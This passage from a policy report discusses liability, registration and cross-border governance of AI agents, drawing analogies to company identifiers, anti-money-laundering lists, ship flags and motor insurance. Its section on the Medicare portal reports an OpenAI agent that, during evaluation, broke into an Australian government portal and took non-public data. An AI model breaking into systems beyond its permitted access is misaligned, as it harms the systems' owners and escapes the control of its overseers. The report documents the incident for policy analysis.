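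That leaves a claim against the operator, whose terms of service will often cap or exclude it. The duties in Warner's draft would probably not help her much, because operators are mainly responsible for a pattern of violations, not for a single expensive hotel booking. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user.

### People who never dealt with the agent

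Contract and payment rules do little for strangers, such as someone an agent libels or whose server it damages. These people have to show that a person or company behind the agent was at fault. Blycha and colleagues argue that deployers can no longer claim an agent's behaviour was unforeseeable, because published incidents have shown that this kind of harm can happen. A court may soon have to consider a similar question in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026. The complaint alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and it covers the Hugging Face attack.

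A stricter option is to make whoever deploys an agent pay for harm even when they are not at fault. Blycha and colleagues warn that this strict liability would discourage the use of agents if firms couldn't practically manage or insure the risk. That is a reason to introduce it together with registration, so that insurers can see what they cover. This approach is the reverse of schemes that cap the losses of registered operators. The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would make developers and deployers liable for harm, restrict unconscionable limits on that liability and require foreign AI providers to register. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a purely financial loss like the hotel bill.

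Liability rules don't help a victim who cannot find the operator, and operators who never register will be the hardest to find. Drivers can be hard to trace too, so EU countries not only require them to carry insurance but also each have a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified vehicles, usually with money from insurers. A similar fund for agents would make honest operators pay for dishonest ones, as motor insurance does with drivers. False claims would be harder to control, though, because even a real victim, such as a pensioner who lost her savings in a phone scam, may be unable to prove that the caller was an AI agent.

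## Whether registration can work across borders

A country can make its own operators register, buy insurance or pay into a compensation fund, but it has much less power over operators abroad. Australia had to deal with a foreign operator in 2026, when an agent run by OpenAI broke into an Australian government website.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics institute. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government portal, and took public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on emails tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the access happened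 during internal training and evaluation.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Australia's security agencies had not detected the breach, and ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that an inquiry would examine why.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. OpenAI may have been unaware of the breach for up to 54 of those days, but it knew for at least 29. Staff at the agency saw the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it arrived.

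An Australian register of agents would probably have made no difference, because OpenAI was not offering this agent to anyone in Australia and could not have known beforehand that a question about medical spending would lead there. An American register modeled on Senator Warner's bill would have left the agent out too, because the bill covers only agents that act for consumers. A register shared by both countries, with an emergency contact for each lab and each government, might have saved most of the nine days the message took to get through Canberra, but it would not have helped Australia notice the breach.

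A reporting deadline would have helped more. If OpenAI had been required to report within three days of documenting the breach, Australia would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did.

Australia is moving towards mandatory AI safety reporting. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, writes that a new regulator will accompany the reporting duty, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the government plans "significant penalties". The penalties should work on OpenAI, which has Australian customers and has apologised, but they would matter much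 less to a small foreign operator with no business in the country.

### Four arrangements

A single world register would let every service look up agents in one place. The domain name system shows that this is technically possible, since a web address leads to the same site from Lisbon and from Perth, and Drake's proposed agent registry copies its structure. This would work well for verification keys, which are not very sensitive, but contact details are harder to share. For years anyone could look up who had registered a domain name, but after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, let registrars hide owners' personal details. A world register of agents would face the same conflict between national laws. Governments would also have to agree on who may delete an entry, and the United States and China seem unlikely to give that power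 to a common body.

With home-country registration and mutual recognition, the travel company in the flight example would register once, for example in Ireland, and airlines in Portugal and Japan would rely on the Irish entry. Small operators would gain most, because they could not afford to register in dozens of countries. The home authority is also best placed to inspect the company or shut it down. But Portugal would depend on Ireland and every other country in the arrangement to check applicants carefully.

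Host-country registration requires foreign operators to register with the local regulator. The EU's AI Act will require non-EU providers to appoint a representative in the EU before selling high-risk systems there. Foreign developers of general-purpose models already need one, apart from some that release open-source models. A representative can give regulators someone within the EU to question. For high-risk systems, the representative must keep the provider's documents available for ten years, cooperate with the authorities, and end the arrangement if the provider breaks the law.

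If a country requires operators to appoint a local representative, only those who want to sell there openly will do so. EU data protection law imposes a similar duty, and in 2021 the Dutch regulator announced a fine of €525,000 against Locatefamily.com, a website that published people's addresses and telephone numbers and had no representative in the EU. A regulator has few ways to collect such a fine from a company with no office or assets in its territory. Complying in many countries would also be expensive. If a representative charged €2,000 a year (an invented figure), an operator active in 50 countries would pay €100,000 a year, which would be a minor expense for a large laboratory but might bankrupt a start-up.

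Private payment networks already span borders. An agent enrolled with Mastercard could in principle buy from merchants in most countries without any treaty, and the network can cut it off everywhere at once. But the networks cover only agents that make payments, and the agent in the Medicare portal was not buying anything. Their reach also depends on politics. Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations in March 2022, and their cards issued by Russian banks stopped working abroad. Other governments may notice that an American company could withdraw their operators' registrations in the same way.

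### The EU's electronic identities

The EU has tried mutual recognition for people's electronic identities. A member state notifies the others of its identity scheme, such as a national ID card with a chip, and they can review its security. Since September 2018, public bodies that require an electronic identity for an online service have had to accept other member states' notified schemes if they are secure enough.

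Cross-border use of national electronic identities in the EU has been disappointing. The European Commission's 2021 reform proposal reported that 14 member states had notified a scheme, giving 59% of EU residents an identity that should work abroad, but only 14% of key public service providers accepted foreign identities. If the two figures were independent, a randomly chosen resident could log in to a randomly chosen provider in another country about 8% of the time (0.59 × 0.14). The Commission described the number of successful cross-border logins as very small, though growing. Member states were legally required to recognise each other's schemes, but somebody still had to connect each service, and most services have few foreign users.

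In 2024 the EU tried again with a law creating a digital wallet, an app that holds a person's identity and other credentials. Every member state must offer one by the end of 2026, and banks and many other large firms must accept it about a year later. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the wallet's designers had citizens in mind. But one rule resembles an agent registry, because a service that wants to read data from wallets must register in its home country and declare which data it will request. Other member states rely on that registration, so the EU is about to test home-country registration on many private firms.

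The EU's rules on recognising ID across borders do not yet extend to agents. Other EU countries must recognise an Estonian's ID card, but no rule appears to oblige the Finnish tax office to recognise the code that Estonia plans to issue for her agent.

### A worldwide code for companies

When Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, regulators struggled to work out who was exposed to it, partly because different databases identified the same firm in different ways. The G20 countries responded by backing the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code for companies and other organisations. A foundation in Switzerland sets the rules and publishes the data for anyone to search. Several dozen issuers worldwide compete for customers, and each checks applicants against sources such as the local company register. The LEI is the closest thing to a world register of operators, and it avoided most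 political disputes by building on national registers.

Companies adopted the Legal Entity Identifier mainly when they had to. The number of codes roughly doubled during 2017, before an EU rule took effect in January 2018 that barred investment firms from trading for eligible clients without one. This supports the idea that a registry grows when registration is a condition of access. By 2025 there were well over 2.5 million codes, still a small fraction of the world's companies. Keeping a registry current is harder. Owners must renew their codes every year, but in recent years they have let between a third and a half of those due for renewal lapse.

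The LEI would fit well into the operator field of an agent's record, since an airline in Japan could then identify a Portuguese travel company without reading Portuguese. The foundation has also developed a digital credential with which a company can prove that a named person may act for it, and the credential could also cover the company's agents. The LEI would not help identify a hobbyist, who is not eligible for one, and it shows only that a company exists, so the people behind the company may still be hard to find.

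### Standards backed by a public list

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat money laundering. It sets standards that more than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow, including the know-your-customer checks that banks make, but it keeps no register of companies or customers. Assessors from other countries review each jurisdiction's laws and how well they work in practice. The FATF then publishes a "grey list" of jurisdictions that have promised to correct serious weaknesses, and a shorter list of those it considers most dangerous.

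No treaty obliges banks to avoid a country on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) grey list, but many become more cautious. The IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Few governments can ignore a loss of that size, and compliance has risen. The FATF reported in 2022 that countries had satisfactorily implemented 76% of its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012.

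The results are much worse for finding out who really owns a company, the part closest to agent registration. Only 52% of the 120 jurisdictions assessed had adequate laws on this, and only 9% met the requirements for effectiveness. After three decades of reviews, governments had become much better at passing the laws than at finding the owners, so a similar body for agent registries would need to test the registries, for instance by applying under a false name. *Global Shell Games* tested company-formation firms this way.

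### What governments propose

Governments differ in what they would ask of a foreign operator, and none of the schemes provides for accepting another country's registration of an agent.

| Government | What a foreign operator would have to do | Recognition of foreign registrations |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Appoint a representative and register its high-risk systems | None |
| United States | Under Warner's bill, presumably register with the FTC like an American operator | None reported |
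| China | File a service for the Chinese public if it meets the test | None; a July proposal concerns shared standards |
| Singapore | Nothing, as its guidance on agents is voluntary | There is no register |
| Estonia | Nothing, as the planned code belongs to an individual | None reported |

Otsuka and colleagues compared the rules in the EU, the United States, China, Japan and Singapore, and consider fragmentation a bigger problem than a lack of regulation. They warn that an agent following the EU's transparency rules could break China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, and they doubt that harmonisation will solve this.

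The United States has concentrated on technical standards. At a summit in India in February 2026, officials from the White House and the Commerce Department appeared with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI to promote protocols that let different companies' agents work together, according to Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Common protocols would let an airline, for example, read a foreign agent's ID, but the airline would still have to decide whether to trust it.

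China has come closest to proposing recognition across borders. At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, its internet regulator presented a global initiative on trust and connections between agents. The text, which Yicai printed in full, calls on countries to invest in research on agent identifiers and mutual recognition, and supports open, non-discriminatory international standards. It also asks countries to respect differences in data protection rules. It does not mention a registry or commit anyone to accept another country's entries. Xinhua lists "mutual recognition of standards" among the initiative's aims, but this is a much smaller step than recognizing each other's registrations, because two countries can use the same ID format and still distrust each other's checks.

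Singapore's main guidance is the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which its digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, published in January 2026. It advises organisations to give each agent an identity that can be traced to a person, a department or another agent that supervises it. Organisations would keep these records themselves. That is a sensible choice for a small trading country that wants foreign agents to do business there, but a foreign company dealing with one of these agents, such as an airline, would have no register where it could look up who is responsible for the agent.

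International talks have so far dealt mostly with incidents and human control. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The reported terms do not include registering agents. Such a channel could be more useful than a register in a case like Australia's if it reaches someone able to stop the agent, but Australia is not a party to this one.

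On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The list does not include registration, but a duty to disclose incidents would address the 29-day delay between OpenAI learning of the breach and Australia learning of it.

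The think tank Brookings published *Shaping global governance of AI agents*, by Signé and Yee Amezaga. According to a Chinese summary on Huxiu, it proposes focusing oversight on what an agent does, why it was allowed to do it and who is responsible. That means monitoring agents as they run, keeping logs, passing serious cases to people and offering remedies to those affected. The summary doesn't mention a register, but it describes a World Economic Forum profile that names an agent's owner and lists its abilities separately from its permissions, which is most of what a registry entry would need. Brookings also held a workshop on interacting agents with the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder. The foundation's resulting memo, *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, argues that current rules cannot cope with risks that arise between different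 operators' systems.

Until governments agree on something more specific, a country harmed by a foreign agent has to rely on general international law. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together, argues that states already have a duty to prevent harm across borders, but notes that international law does not directly bind companies. Australia could therefore complain to the US government about an OpenAI agent, but it would need its own laws to act against OpenAI.

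### Registering in the laxest country

If countries accept each other's registrations, an operator can register in the country with the loosest checks. Shipowners have done this for decades. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity, although most of the owners are based elsewhere. Registering an agent abroad would be easier than registering a ship, since it might take only an online form and a shell company.

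Ship inspections offer a partial model for dealing with weak foreign registries. Under the 1982 Paris Memorandum, European countries and Canada inspect visiting ships whatever flag they fly. They publish a ranking of flags based on how often inspectors detain their ships, inspect ships with low-ranked flags more often, and ban some ships that have been detained repeatedly. A similar ranking of agent registries would let an airline immediately accept bookings by agents from well-run registries and ask users to confirm the rest. The ranking would need reliable figures on fraud by country of registration, which nobody collects yet. It could also be unfair to honest operators in countries with weak registries, who cannot improve those registries themselves.

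Countries could also stop operators from choosing where to register by requiring them to register where they are really managed. This is harder to enforce because companies can move managers or create subsidiaries, so other countries also need a say. EU data protection law gives the lead to the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base, which for many American technology firms is Ireland, but lets other regulators object. In December 2020 the Irish regulator proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. Other regulators objected, and after a binding decision by their joint board in 2021 the fine came to €225 million. This system works in the EU because its members share a legislature and a court, which the United States and China do not.

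Motor insurance handles cross-border claims without a shared court. Under the Green Card system, which covers nearly 50 countries, a driver's insurance from home is valid abroad. If a Polish driver injures someone in Spain, a Spanish office handles the claim and can recover the money from its Polish counterpart if the insurer doesn't pay. A country that insures its drivers badly therefore bears part of the cost. Under a similar system for AI agents, a pensioner deceived over the telephone by a foreign agent could claim in her own country and language, and each country would have a financial reason to check whom it registers. But governments would first have to make operators buy insurance, set up national offices with enough money to pay claims, and decide who pays when nobody can establish where an agent came from.
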